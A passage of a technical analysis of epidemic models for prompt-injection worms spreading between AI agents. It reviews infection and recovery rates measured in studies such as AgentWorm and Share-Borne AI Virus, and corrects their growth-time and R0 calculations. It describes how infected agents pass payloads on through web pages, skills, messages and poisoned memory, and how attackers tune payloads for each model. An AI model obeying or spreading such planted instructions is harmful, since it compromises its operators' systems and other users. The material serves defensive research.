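The 47 rounds come from the differential equation, but agents that chat in rounds follow the recurrence. While carriers are rare, the recurrence multiplies their number by $1 + g = 1.3$ each round, and the equation multiplies it by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$. The continuous growth rates are $\ln 1.3 \approx 0.26$ per round for the recurrence and 0.30 for the equation.

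This is because a newly infected agent in the equation begins infecting others at once, just as interest that is compounded continuously begins earning interest at once. Under the chat rules, the agent has to wait for the next round.

A difference of 0.04 looks harmless, but it compounds over dozens of rounds. These are the predictions for one initial carrier among a million agents, at the default values:

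| Rounds elapsed | Carriers, differential equation | Carriers, recurrence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20 agents | 14 agents |
| 20 | 403 agents | 190 agents |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 40 | 13% | 3.5% |
| 47 | 48% | 18% |
| 54 | 70% | 54% |
| 60 | 74% | 71% |

Under the recurrence, carriers pass the halfway mark in round 54, not in round 47 as the equation predicts. An error of about six rounds is tolerable for forecasting when half the agents will be infected. The error is more serious for forecasting the number of agents infected in round 40, because the equation's figure is almost four times too high.

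The recurrence and the differential equation have the same threshold and endemic level, because both stop changing when $\beta c(1-c)/2 = \gamma c$. Near the endemic level the recurrence is faster, closing 30% of the remaining gap each round while the equation closes 26%, but this doesn't make up for the delay that built up earlier.

Discrete versions of this kind of equation are notorious for overshooting, oscillating and even behaving chaotically when growth per step is large. That can't happen here. Because $\beta$ is a probability, $g$ is at most one half, and above the threshold a higher carrier share in one round always leads to a higher share in the next. A population that starts below the endemic level therefore climbs towards it without ever jumping past it. (This is about the average. Chance can still push a real population above the line.)

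Replacing $g$ with $\ln(1+g)$ in the formula for $T$ corrects the timing and gives 54 rounds for the default values. The equation overstates the speed of spread by only about 2% at $g = 0.05$, but by 14% at 0.3 and 23% at the maximum of 0.5. An example in *Agent Smith* uses that maximum, with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$. Gu and colleagues calculate that infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. The recurrence gives 17, but their point holds because that is still very few extra rounds for a thousand times as many agents.

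I expect most modellers will do better to iterate the recurrence, which takes one column of a spreadsheet, and use the closed-form solution to see how the answer depends on the inputs.

### Which steps need a large population

In a finite population, $c_t(1-c_t)$ slightly underestimates the chance for a pair, because an agent can't be paired with itself. If one of four agents is a carrier, its partner is certainly susceptible, but $1-c_t$ gives a chance of only 75%. The exact expression is larger by a factor of $N/(N-1)$. For 128 agents the difference is less than 1%, so it can be ignored except in very small teams.

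Replacing the random number of new infections with its average is a bigger step. Gu and colleagues justify it by noting that, for large $N$, the variance of new infections as a share of the population is close to zero. This is correct, but the average is a good approximation only when there are many carriers, not just many agents. According to the recurrence, a lone carrier among a million agents creates 0.4 new carriers in the first round. In reality it creates one with probability 0.4 and none with probability 0.6, regardless of the other 999,998 agents.

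Sometimes the chain dies before it gets going. To find out how often, let $q$ be the probability that a chain starting from one carrier dies out. After one round the carrier still has the image with probability 0.9 and has created a second carrier with probability 0.4. The chain dies only if every carrier's chain dies, so, treating the two events as independent,

$$q = (0.1 + 0.9q)(0.6 + 0.4q)$$

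which has the solutions $q = 1$ and $q = 1/6$, and the smaller one is the answer. About one in six introductions fails. The continuous-time rule, $1/R_0$, would put the figure at one in four. It's too pessimistic for the attacker because in continuous time a carrier can lose the payload before it has had any chance to pass it on, whereas here every carrier gets at least one round. Starting from three carriers instead of one cuts the risk of failure to about 0.5%.

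Luck in the early rounds also shifts the whole curve earlier or later. A chain that happens to double quickly reaches the steep part a few rounds before one that stalls, so a single run three rounds early or late is not evidence against the model.

Once the outbreak has settled, the carrier share fluctuates less in larger populations. At the default values, it typically varies by about 4 percentage points either side of 75% with 128 agents, and by about 0.05 points with a million.

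### Which steps need constant rates

The recurrence describes one round and uses only that round's average $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so the rates don't have to be constant. A modeller who has measured different values for different rounds can plug them in round by round.

Everything after the recurrence does require constant $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The closed solution, the logarithmic arrival time and the endemic level all depend on $g$ staying the same from round to round. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ drift, meeting the threshold $\beta > 2\gamma$ in round 1 shows only that the outbreak is growing in that round. A payload whose $\beta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.15 by round 30 spreads quickly at first and then dies out.

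The term $\gamma c_t$ also doesn't account for how long a carrier has had the image, although in a fixed-length album a recently added image should be less likely to be dropped than an old one.

### The same equation in later defence papers

*Cowpox*, a later paper on defences by Wu and colleagues, reuses this model's differential equation, endemic level and threshold, with the stated aim of lowering $\beta$ and raising $\gamma$. It adds agents with a cure and derives the new recurrences in the same way, assuming a large population and replacing actual changes with expected ones. Any weakness in that step therefore carries over, and the paper's main simulations use only 128 agents.

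*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) keeps the recurrence and skips the differential equation, which avoids the timing error. But it overstates what the threshold implies by claiming that the infection rate "monotonically increases" whenever $\beta > 2\gamma$, leading to widespread compromise. The rate increases only if it starts below the endemic level. At the default values, for example, the share of carriers falls from 90% to 75%. Crossing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a widespread outbreak, since with $\beta = 0.22$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ the share settles at 9%.

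Ma and colleagues then write a more general set of equations for benign, infected and cured agents, and there the recovery term changes form. In their recurrence a carrier recovers on its own, at a rate proportional to the number of carriers. In the general version every change of state, including recovery, comes from a meeting between two agents, so recoveries are proportional to the product of the carrier share and the benign share. If nobody has been cured, the expected change per round is

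$$\frac{(\beta - \gamma)\, c\,(1-c)}{2}$$

The threshold is now $\beta = \gamma$ instead of $\beta = 2\gamma$, and there is no endemic level because the carriers either vanish or take over completely. With $\beta = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the outbreak dies out in the first version and reaches every agent in the second.

This is probably a side effect of fitting all the transitions into one formula rather than a deliberate claim about recovery. The second version still has some basis, because a carrier's album turns over only when another agent sends it something. Anyone reusing the model should decide which kind of recovery their agents have before quoting a threshold.

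## Measuring the infection probability and the recovery rate

Gu and colleagues picked $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ to illustrate their curves. Anyone modelling a real system has to measure both. Researchers have run thousands of trials that bear on $\beta$ but very few that bear on $\gamma$, so a published $R_0 = c\beta/\gamma$ may well combine a measured $\beta$ with a guessed $\gamma$.

### One-hop trials

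The direct way to estimate $\beta$ is to let one carrier interact with one clean agent, check whether the clean agent has become a carrier, reset everything and repeat. If $x$ of $n$ clean agents become carriers, the estimate is $\hat\beta = x/n$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat\beta(1-\hat\beta)/n}$. The reset is needed because an agent that remembers the previous trial is no longer clean, and the standard error formula assumes independent trials.

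In their AgentWorm trials, Zhang and colleagues ran several OpenClaw agents on one machine. The agents had separate files and could reach each other only through a simulated message channel. The researchers scripted the first agent's infection and the test prompts, and left every decision in between to the agents. They combined three infection routes (a web page that the infected agent links to, an add-on "skill" that it recommends, and a direct message) with three harmful commands and ran each of the nine combinations 50 times, for 450 trials per model. The attack succeeded in 84% of trials with Minimax-M2.5, 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% with GLM-5 and with Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% with Kimi-K2.5.

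Kimi-K2.5 had 180 successes in 450 trials, a rate of 0.4. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/450} = 0.023$, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 0.355 to 0.445, which is quite precise for a measurement of AI agents.

(These rates use the three-part definition of infection, which leaves out carriers without symptoms. Counting every agent that passed the payload on gives 95%, 89%, 63%, 64% and 55% in the order Minimax, DeepSeek, GLM-5, Nemotron, Kimi.)

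The interval only accounts for sampling error with one particular mixture of attacks. Kimi-K2.5's 40% is an average over nine combinations whose rates range from 16% to 74%, and a real outbreak would probably use one of them. With 50 trials per combination, the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest rates are roughly 8–29% and 60–84%, which don't overlap.

Zhang and colleagues' figures show that success varied with the command, although they conclude that it depends entirely on the channel. Averaged over models and channels, the three commands succeeded in 69%, 62% and 57% of 750 trials each, and the gap between the first and the last is almost five standard errors. The order also changes with the model. The command that fetches further instructions from the attacker's server was the most successful of the three on Minimax-M2.5 (94%) and the least successful on Kimi-K2.5 (26%). Some of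 this variation comes from agents refusing to run a command they have already stored, but in Minimax's web-page trials the share that passed the payload on also varied with the command, from 78% to 96%.

The attack messages also followed fixed templates, and more trials of the same kind would not fix this, because repeating one wording 50 times shows only how the model responds to that wording. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different framing could change how readily each model complies, and an attacker could try several and keep the one that works best. But they expect lower rates in real channels than in the testbed, because other messages would compete for the agent's attention and people might notice a strange request.

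The infection probability also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers adapted the skill attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, the payload infected Minimax-M2.5 in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% through the same channel on OpenClaw. A measured $\beta$ is therefore specific to a combination of model, framework, channel and payload, and can't safely be reused if any of them changes.

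Experiments on whole teams don't measure $\beta$ directly. In the coding-team runs of *Mind Viruses*, one infected agent messages five clean ones, which can also message each other over 30 turns. The share infected at the end therefore includes both agents infected by the first agent and agents infected by each other. The test for infection was also strict, because a language model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3 and only a 3 counted. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing to that file in the runs about AI welfare, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited capability, so its score there is weak evidence of whether it took up the idea.

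### Does a second attempt count as a new toss?

The SIS and SIR equations assume that each contact transmits the infection independently and with the same probability. AgentWorm's retries allow a test of this assumption, because Zhang and colleagues report success rates after the first attempt and after up to three. If attempts were independent with first-attempt success rate $a$, at least one of three would succeed with probability $1-(1-a)^3$. For Minimax-M2.5 that is $1 - 0.38^3$, or 95%, but only 84% of trials succeeded. For Kimi-K2.5 the formula gives 53%, but only 40% succeeded.

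However, this comparison makes the independence assumption look less accurate than it is. As the procedure is described, the carrier tries again only if the payload has not reached the other agent's configuration file. If an agent stores the payload but refuses to run it, the attempt counts as a failure and the carrier does not try again.

It is possible to allow for this roughly. With Minimax-M2.5, 96% of trials ended with the payload stored and 84% succeeded overall, so a stored payload led to success $0.84/0.96 = 87.5\%$ of the time. A first-attempt success rate of 62% then implies that about 71% of first attempts got the payload stored. Three independent attempts would store it in 97.5% of trials and succeed in $0.975 \times 0.875$, or 85%. The last column repeats this calculation for the other models:

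| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Independent, every failure retried | Independent, only storage failures retried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% | 81% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% | 79% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% | 77% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% | 45% |

For Minimax and DeepSeek, the retries look much like independent attempts, and Kimi's shortfall of five points could be chance. GLM-5 and Nemotron fall more than 20 points short of the independent prediction, which chance can't explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction weakens a model's guardrails. If it did, later attempts would succeed more often than the first, and the totals would exceed the independent prediction, but none of the five models' totals do.

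There are two plausible reasons for the shortfall in GLM-5 and Nemotron. An agent that has refused once may tend to refuse again, or the shortfall may come from averaging over combinations with different infection rates. GLM-5 was infected in 90% of trials through the skill channel but in only 39% through each of the others, so most retries went to combinations that rarely worked. We can't separate the two explanations because the published first-attempt rates are averages over all nine combinations.

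If refusals do persist, a constant $\beta$ gets the start of an outbreak right and the end wrong. Suppose a payload infects 56% of agents on first contact, with one contact per round and $\gamma = 0.1$. If every contact is a new toss, $R_0 = 5.6$ and the endemic level is $1 - 1/5.6$, or 82%. Now suppose instead that 56% of agents always catch the payload and 44% never do. Carriers can then only infect the vulnerable share $v = 0.56$, so

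$$\frac{di}{dt} = c\, i\,(v - i) - \gamma\, i$$

and the outbreak settles at $v - \gamma/c$, or 46%. $R_0$ is still 5.6 and the first rounds look the same. Real agents probably lie somewhere in between, so it is worth exposing each resistant agent several more times before settling on a value of $\beta$.

### Splitting exposure into encounter and conversion

In a working population nobody arranges the contacts, so an agent may stay clean because it never encountered the payload, not because it resisted it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* separates these cases by looking at what happened when an assistant known to be clean read a file that the judge had examined. Its 36 test groups cover six settings, from customer support to social gatherings, at six levels of activity. Each group runs for 10 to 20 time steps, and the researchers ran every group twice per model.

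The encounter rate, the share of clean agents' reads that landed on an infected file, was between 0.18 and 0.55 depending on the model. The conversion rate, the share of those encounters that infected the agent, was much higher. It ranged from 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 1.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with Kimi-K2.6 at 0.76 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.94. If the two rates are not separated, the same payload could look strong or weak depending on where it is measured. At a conversion rate of 0.69, a clean agent's read leads to infection 12% of the time if the encounter rate is 0.18 and 38% of the time if it is 0.55.

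Conversion varies less than encounter but is not constant. Pooled over models, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.88 across the six settings. For Luna and Kimi, it fell to about 0.55 in the busiest groups, which were also the largest and longest.

Some assistants may also be persistently resistant, but the evidence is weak. In a follow-up with groups of 30, one Luna assistant read six infected file versions and never adopted the goal. If each read independently converts an assistant with probability 0.69, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,100. At 0.55 it is about 1 in 120, so one such case among the follow-up's 90 Luna assistants would not be very surprising.

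When an infected assistant sends a new file to an outside service run by the attacker, the service puts a fresh copy of the payload into it. The assistant only has to keep the goal and a short instruction, so these rates don't measure how well it would copy the whole payload unaided.

Second, the researchers tuned the payload separately for each model and stopped once it reached a second assistant in more than half of their development runs. This took 109 runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for Luna. They stopped tuning for Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when the rate was about 20%. Luna's rate was about 10% after a similar number of runs, so a conversion rate measured early in the search can badly understate what a patient attacker could achieve. Comparing models by conversion rate also leaves out how many runs each one took. AgentWorm uses one set of templates for all models,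 which makes its differences between models easier to interpret, but its rates are probably further from the worst case.

### Chains that run out of time

The same study measures how many hops an infection travels. An assistant infected directly by the planted file is at hop 1, an assistant infected by the first assistant's file is at hop 2, and so on. A chain may stop at hop 4 because the payload failed or because the simulation ended, and counting both as failures makes the payload look weaker than it is.

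A run can end before it shows where a chain would have stopped, just as a medical trial can close while some patients are still alive. Statisticians call such observations censored. *Share-Borne AI Virus* treats a chain as censored if everyone is infected at the end, or if the run ends within three time steps of the chain reaching its deepest hop. Nine in ten hops followed the previous one within three steps. Any other chain counts as having stopped.

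The researchers then estimate survival in two ways. The first, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, goes hop by hop. If $n_j$ runs reached hop $j$ and $d_j$ of them are known to have stopped there, a fraction $1 - d_j/n_j$ carried on, and multiplying these fractions gives the share of chains still alive at any depth. The second assumes that the chance of reaching one more hop, the continuation probability $p$, is the same at every depth. Let $h$ be the number of hops after the first, added up over all runs, and $d$ the number of chains that really stopped. Each of those hops is a success and each stopped chain is a failure, so

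$$\hat p = \frac{h}{h + d}$$ Take five runs that reach hops 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, where the last two ran out of time. They contain $0+1+2+3+3 = 9$ successes and 3 failures, so $\hat p = 9/12 = 0.75$. Treating all five as failures would give $9/14$, or 0.64.

The estimates of $p$ are 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna (95% interval 0.63–0.77), 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At 0.71, the number of surviving chains halves about every two hops. The DeepSeek estimate rests on only four chains that stopped, because the other 65 runs were censored. A constant $p$ fits the data only fairly well. For GPT-OSS-120B, it implies that about 64% of chains are still alive at hop 7, while the hop-by-hop estimate is 73%.

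The three-step window probably makes the estimates for Luna and Kimi a little low. The researchers found that windows of two to four steps change the results by at most 0.04. But in one of the 30-assistant runs, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in circulation. In the short runs, such a chain would have counted as ended.

### Continuation is neither β nor R

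It is tempting to read 0.71 as an infection probability, or to compare it with the epidemic threshold and conclude that the outbreak shrinks. Both would be wrong. Continuation is the chance that *somebody* catches the payload at the next hop. If one carrier at the current depth has contact with $m$ clean agents, and each contact infects independently with probability $\beta$, then

$$p = 1 - (1-\beta)^m \qquad\text{while}\qquad R = m\beta$$

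Here is what a continuation probability of 0.71 could mean:

| Clean agents reached per carrier | β | R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.20 |

A value of 0.71 is compatible with an outbreak below or above the threshold. If several carriers are at the same depth, each needs to infect even less often. Because $p$ never exceeds 1, while $R$ can be any positive number, comparing $p$ with 1 doesn't show whether an outbreak is above the threshold.

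Continuation equals $\beta$ only in a relay where each carrier meets exactly one clean agent. AgentWorm's multi-hop test was such a relay, with per-hop success rates from 0.74 to 0.96 depending on the channel. The rate was lowest for direct messages, where each agent rewords the payload. Estimating $R$ requires knowing who infected whom, which the shared-file study worked out only for its 30-assistant runs.

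### How long a carrier stays infected

The evidence on $\gamma$ is much thinner. AgentWorm's payload survived five restarts in all 90 trials (ten for each combination of channel and command), but no losses in $n$ trials doesn't prove a loss rate of zero. The largest rate that would still produce no losses with 5% probability is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which for 90 trials is 3.3% over five restarts, or about 0.7% per restart. (Wu and colleagues use the same formula to show that zero harmful outcomes in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9%.)

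An infected OpenClaw agent hardly ever cleans itself, but Zhang and colleagues set recovery at 5% per interaction cycle in their population projection to represent operators who occasionally reset an agent. Including resets is reasonable, but they have no data on how often operators do this. They also try 50%, which makes $R_0 = c\beta/\gamma$ ten times smaller than at 5%. Varying Kimi-K2.5's infection rate across its 95% interval changes $R_0$ by only about 11% either way.

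In the studies so far, payloads in ordinary memory have faded little, even as agents rewrite their notes. The infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept the goal and the spreading instructions for as long as the researchers followed them. *MemPoison* (2026) planted a malicious memory and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the system merged, updated and deleted entries. The attack's success rate stayed high throughout, although merging lowered the agent's accuracy from 0.93 to 0.81. The researchers designed the planted entry to sit apart from ordinary memories so that updates would be less likely to overwrite it. A payload designed without this protection might fade faster.

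The rate may also depend on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) put one poisoned observation into a sequence of tasks and followed it through five memory systems, which keep information as linked notes, graphs, layered stores or extracted facts. All five were vulnerable, but what happened afterwards differed greatly between them. The paper distinguishes an original poisoned entry that comes back later from new entries that the agent writes after acting on it. An agent may therefore still be a carrier after its original entry has vanished.

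One of their measures, the share of later sessions in which the poison is retrieved, does not give the recovery rate $\gamma$. A session may retrieve nothing because its task was unrelated, even though the poison is still in storage.

Deliberate cleaning is uncertain for a similar reason. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the places where a deleted memory can leave traces, including raw dialogue logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores. If a clean-up misses one of these traces, the payload may return when the agent next reads that trace. The survey also describes After-DeleteBench, a benchmark whose design would suit epidemic models too. It compares agents that saw some content and then had it deleted with agents that never saw it, and checks whether the content returns in a later session.

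*MemSecBench* (2026) identifies the lack of a controlled benchmark that follows malicious content from when it is written to a verified consequence and then a selective repair. Wu and colleagues also did not measure the recovery rate, among other quantities.

A simple experiment could estimate the recovery rate $\gamma$. Researchers would infect a set of agents, isolate them from other carriers, let them do normal work, and record when each one loses the payload. They would then divide the number of losses by the total number of rounds that carriers spent infected. If 50 carriers are followed for up to 20 rounds, and 12 lose the payload after ten rounds on average, the total is $12 \times 10 + 38 \times 20 = 880$ carrier-rounds, so $\hat\gamma = 12/880$, or 1.4% per round. Dividing 12 by 50 would give 24%, which is the chance of losing the payload at some point in 20 rounds.

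That covers only the cases where an agent loses the payload without intervention. The rate at which operators notice and clean infected agents has to be estimated from records of real incidents, and for a payload like AgentWorm's it accounts for practically all of $\gamma$.

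## Projecting an outbreak across a large population

Zhang and colleagues used the success rates from their AgentWorm trials to project how the payload would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number active in the project's telemetry in April 2026. They put these rates into an SIS model with even mixing and five contacts per carrier per cycle, and calculated a curve for each language model. At a recovery rate of 5% per cycle, representing sporadic monitoring, the infected share settles at 95–97%. At 50%, representing aggressive clean-up in every cycle, it settles at 37–58%.

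### From success rates to curves

Let ASR be the attack success rate, the share of trials in which a carrier infected a clean agent, and let $k$ be the number of agents a carrier contacts per cycle ($c$ in the general SIS equation). While almost all agents are susceptible, a carrier creates $k \cdot \text{ASR}$ new carriers per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5 that is $5 \times 0.40 = 2.0$, so one carrier becomes three, including itself, by the end of the cycle.

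Putting 2.0 into a continuous SIS equation as the infection rate would overstate the growth, just as it did for the agents that chat in pairs. One carrier would become $e^{2.0} = 7.4$ in a cycle. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the continuous rate $\beta_c$ that gives the right multiple. A rate $\beta_c$ multiplies the carriers by $e^{\beta_c}$ per cycle, and setting this equal to $1 + k\cdot\text{ASR}$ gives

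$$\beta_c = \ln(1 + k\cdot\text{ASR})$$

They treat recovery in the same way. A carrier keeps the payload through one cycle with probability $1-\gamma$, which has to equal $e^{-\gamma_c}$, so

$$\gamma_c = -\ln(1-\gamma)$$

The second conversion is standard. *The limitations of discrete-time approaches to continuous-time contagion dynamics* (Fennell, Melnik and Gleeson, 2016) gives the exact probability that a node with recovery rate $\mu$ recovers within a time $\Delta t$ as $1-e^{-\mu\Delta t}$. Solving for $\mu$ gives $\gamma_c$. The conversion changes a 5% recovery rate only slightly, to 0.051, but raises a 50% rate to 0.69.

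The endemic level is then $1 - \gamma_c/\beta_c$. Here is the whole calculation for five contacts per cycle:

| Model | ASR | $k\cdot$ASR | $\beta_c$ | $\beta_c/\gamma_c$ at 5% | Endemic level at 5% | $\beta_c/\gamma_c$ at 50% | Endemic level at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 1.65 | 32 | 97% | 2.4 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 3.9 | 1.59 | 31 | 97% | 2.3 | 56% |
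| GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.34 | 26 | 96% | 1.9 | 48% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.10 | 21 | 95% | 1.6 | 37% |

The calculation reproduces both published ranges. At 5% recovery, the choice of language model makes almost no difference to the endemic level, even though the payload infects Minimax agents twice as often as Kimi agents. At 50% recovery, the endemic levels differ by 21 percentage points between models.

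These success rates don't count carriers that pass the payload on without running the attacker's command. Using the propagation rates instead (0.95 for Minimax, 0.55 for Kimi) raises the range at 50% recovery from 37–58% to 48–60%.

### Two quantities called R0

Zhang and colleagues use the name $R_0$ for two different columns of that table. One is $k\cdot\text{ASR}$, the new infections per carrier per cycle, which runs from 2.0 to 4.2. The other is the SIS ratio $\beta_c/\gamma_c$, which runs from 21 to 32 at 5% recovery.

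The SIS ratio sets the threshold. It exceeds 1 when $(1+k\cdot\text{ASR})(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 1, which is the condition for the number of carriers to grow from one cycle to the next. The other quantity leaves recovery out, so it can be wrong in both directions. Take the pooled success rate of 0.63:

- With one contact per cycle and 5% recovery, $k\cdot\text{ASR}$ is 0.63, which looks safe. But carriers multiply by $1.63 \times 0.95 = 1.55$ per cycle and the outbreak settles at 90%.
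- With two contacts and 60% recovery, $k\cdot\text{ASR}$ is 1.26, which looks dangerous. But carriers multiply by $2.26 \times 0.4 = 0.90$ and the outbreak dies out.

Calling new infections per cycle $R_0$ is also wrong by the usual definition. Cushing and Diekmann, in *The many guises of R0 (a didactic note)*, define $R_0$ as the expected number of offspring over an individual's lifetime. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn that it is not "a rate over time", and new infections per cycle is such a rate.

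The label "$R_0$" is confusing in an earlier version of the AgentWorm paper, which calls the attack ClawWorm. That version used an SI model, in which carriers never recover. It calculated "$R_0$" as 0.645 for one contact per cycle, but said the whole population would be infected anyway, "regardless of $R_0$". This happens because a carrier that never recovers keeps infecting others as long as it can find susceptible agents, so the number it infects over its lifetime has no upper limit in a large population. The current version improves the model by adding recovery, but still calls $k\cdot\text{ASR}$ "$R_0$".

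The values of 21 to 32 also aren't the number of agents each carrier infects. At 5% recovery, a new Minimax carrier stays infected for $0.95/0.05 = 19$ further cycles on average. At 4.2 infections per cycle, it would infect about 80 agents if all the others stayed susceptible. The SIS ratio is only 32 because $\beta_c$ is 1.65, not 4.2. The ratio and the number infected cross 1 at the same point, so either can serve as a threshold. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011) found the same with a single model of malaria: different methods gave many values of $R_0$ that had only the threshold at 1 in common.

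### Five cycles or eight?

In its Minimax results, the paper states that a population of such agents would be nearly saturated within about 5 cycles, but its projection gives 7–8 cycles.

The second figure is about right for Minimax. With one initial carrier and 5% recovery, the continuous curve reaches 7% of agents after five cycles, 63% after seven, 87% after eight and 95% after nine. Applying the same rules one cycle at a time gives a slightly faster spread, reaching 80% after seven cycles and 95% after eight. Among Kimi agents, the outbreak takes about 10 cycles to reach half the population and 13 to reach 90%.

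Five cycles is too short under the projection's own assumptions. Even if all five contacts always succeeded and no carrier ever recovered, the number of carriers would grow sixfold per cycle. One initial carrier would become $6^5 = 7{,}776$ after five cycles, or 19% of the population.

The figure of 5 probably comes from using 4.2 directly as a continuous rate. On that curve, the expected number of uninfected agents drops below one after $2\ln(40{,}000)/4.2 = 5.0$ cycles. The same estimate appears in the earlier version, so it may have been carried over when the model changed.

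It could still be closer to the truth if a cycle is long, because the conversion makes every new carrier wait for the next cycle before it infects anyone. In an infection trace from the paper, a newly infected agent passed the payload on 90 seconds after writing it into its own configuration. The $\ln(1+k\cdot\text{ASR})$ conversion is reasonable if a cycle lasts a few minutes, but if it lasts a day, several generations fit into one cycle and the conversion underestimates the growth rate. Zhang and colleagues don't give the length of a cycle in hours, so neither figure can be used to work out how long operators would have to react.

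### When the order of events decides

The outbreak fails in one projected case, which has one contact per cycle, the pooled success rate of 0.63 and 50% recovery. The published curve for this case stays at zero. The conversion gives a growth factor of $1.63 \times 0.5 = 0.82$ per cycle, so 100 carriers would fall to one in about 23 cycles.

That factor depends on which agents are cleaned and when. Multiplying 1.63 by 0.5 is right only if new carriers are as likely to be cleaned as old ones, so that an agent infected in the morning has a 50% chance of losing the payload that night. The product is the same if cleaning comes before infection, because half the carriers are cleaned before they can pass the payload on.

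Now suppose instead that operators make a list of carriers at the start of the cycle and get through half of it by the end, while everyone on the list keeps chatting. All carriers have their contact, and the agents they infect aren't on the list. The growth factor is then

$$(1-\gamma) + k\cdot\text{ASR} = 0.5 + 0.63 = 1.13$$

and the outbreak persists. It settles where new infections balance recoveries, at $1 - 0.5/0.63 = 21\%$. It is slow, needing roughly 75 cycles to get halfway there from one carrier, but it doesn't die out. The success rate, the number of contacts and the recovery rate are the same in both cases.

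Published models also differ on this point. In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (Gómez, Arenas and colleagues, 2009), carriers can transmit and recover in the same step. With one contact per step, the infection persists if the infection probability exceeds the recovery probability, so it persists at 0.63 and 0.50 respectively. An agent that has just recovered can also be reinfected within the same step, both in this model and in *Bifurcation analysis of the Microscopic Markov Chain Approach to contact-based epidemic spreading* (2022). Solving the full 2009 equation for these values, with contacts spread evenly over a large population, gives an endemic level of about 27%.

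*Unifying Markov Chain Approach for Disease and Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* (2016) describes a model in which no node can spread the disease and recover in the same step. To compare it with the traditional model, the paper replaces the recovery probability $\delta$ with $\delta/(1-\delta)$. A recovery probability of 50% becomes 1, and 0.63 is below that, so the outbreak dies. AgentWorm's conversion implies the same condition, because $(1+k\cdot\text{ASR})(1-\gamma) > 1$ rearranges to $k\cdot\text{ASR} > \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

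The dispute isn't confined to a clearance of exactly 50%. With one contact per cycle, the first order stops the outbreak at any recovery rate above 39%, and the second only above 63%. The endemic level changes as well. These are the values for the pooled success rate:

| Contacts per cycle | 5% recovery, paper's conversion | 50% recovery, paper's conversion | 50% recovery, new infections spared |
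| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | dies out | 21% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% | 52% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 98% | 73% | 67% |

(For the last column, each susceptible agent's risk per cycle is $1-(1-\text{ASR}\cdot i)^k$. The column levels off at two thirds because a cleaned agent has to wait for the next cycle before it can catch the payload again.)

The gap is biggest at two contacts. The conversion to continuous time doesn't cause it, because following the paper's order one cycle at a time gives 16%, counted just after the clean-up.

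With five contacts, the order of contact and cleaning also determines whether operators can stop an outbreak by cleaning alone. Under the paper's conversion, they would have to clean more than 67% of carriers per cycle to stop an outbreak among Kimi agents and more than 81% among Minimax agents. But if each carrier has its five contacts before anyone cleans it, and the clean-up misses the new infections, even cleaning every listed carrier in every cycle fails at first, because each has already infected two to four other agents.

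At 5% recovery, the two orders give almost the same curve because few carriers recover in the cycle in which they caught the payload. Fennell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on a random network of 10,000 nodes. They measured the threshold as the ratio of infection probability to recovery probability. It was 0.25, as theory predicts, when the recovery probability was 0.1 per step, but fell to 0.20 when every infected node recovered at each step. They recommend simulating individual events in continuous time when the real process is continuous. The process may not be continuous for agents. If they are reset every night, for example, a modeller should simulate that timetable.

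### How far to trust it

The success rates were measured, but the five contacts, the two recovery rates and the even mixing were assumed. Zhang and colleagues call five contacts conservative, but the encounters in their testbed were scripted, so it could not show how many peers a real agent meets.

The researchers expect slower spread in practice because real channels are busier, people might step in, some operators restrict file writes or commands, and some platforms cut or filter long messages. They ran no experiments to isolate the effect of particular wordings or the number of retries, either of which may have raised or lowered the rates for some models.

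At 5% recovery and five contacts, the outbreak stays above the threshold as long as more than about 1% of contacts succeed. Kimi's 40% success rate would have to fall almost fortyfold to reach that level, so lower success rates alone would delay the outbreak but probably not prevent it. At 50% recovery, the success rate has to stay above 20%, and Kimi's is only twice that.

The endemic levels are more sensitive than the threshold to differences among agents. If half of all Minimax agents had settings that blocked the payload completely, the level at 50% recovery would drop from 58% to about 19% of the population. If 44% of GLM-5 agents always refused and the rest always complied, the level at 5% recovery would be 54% instead of 96%.

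A steady level of infection also requires the payload to keep working as it is copied. At 50% recovery, the average carrier after 50 cycles would be about 35 hops from the first carrier. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of at most five hops.

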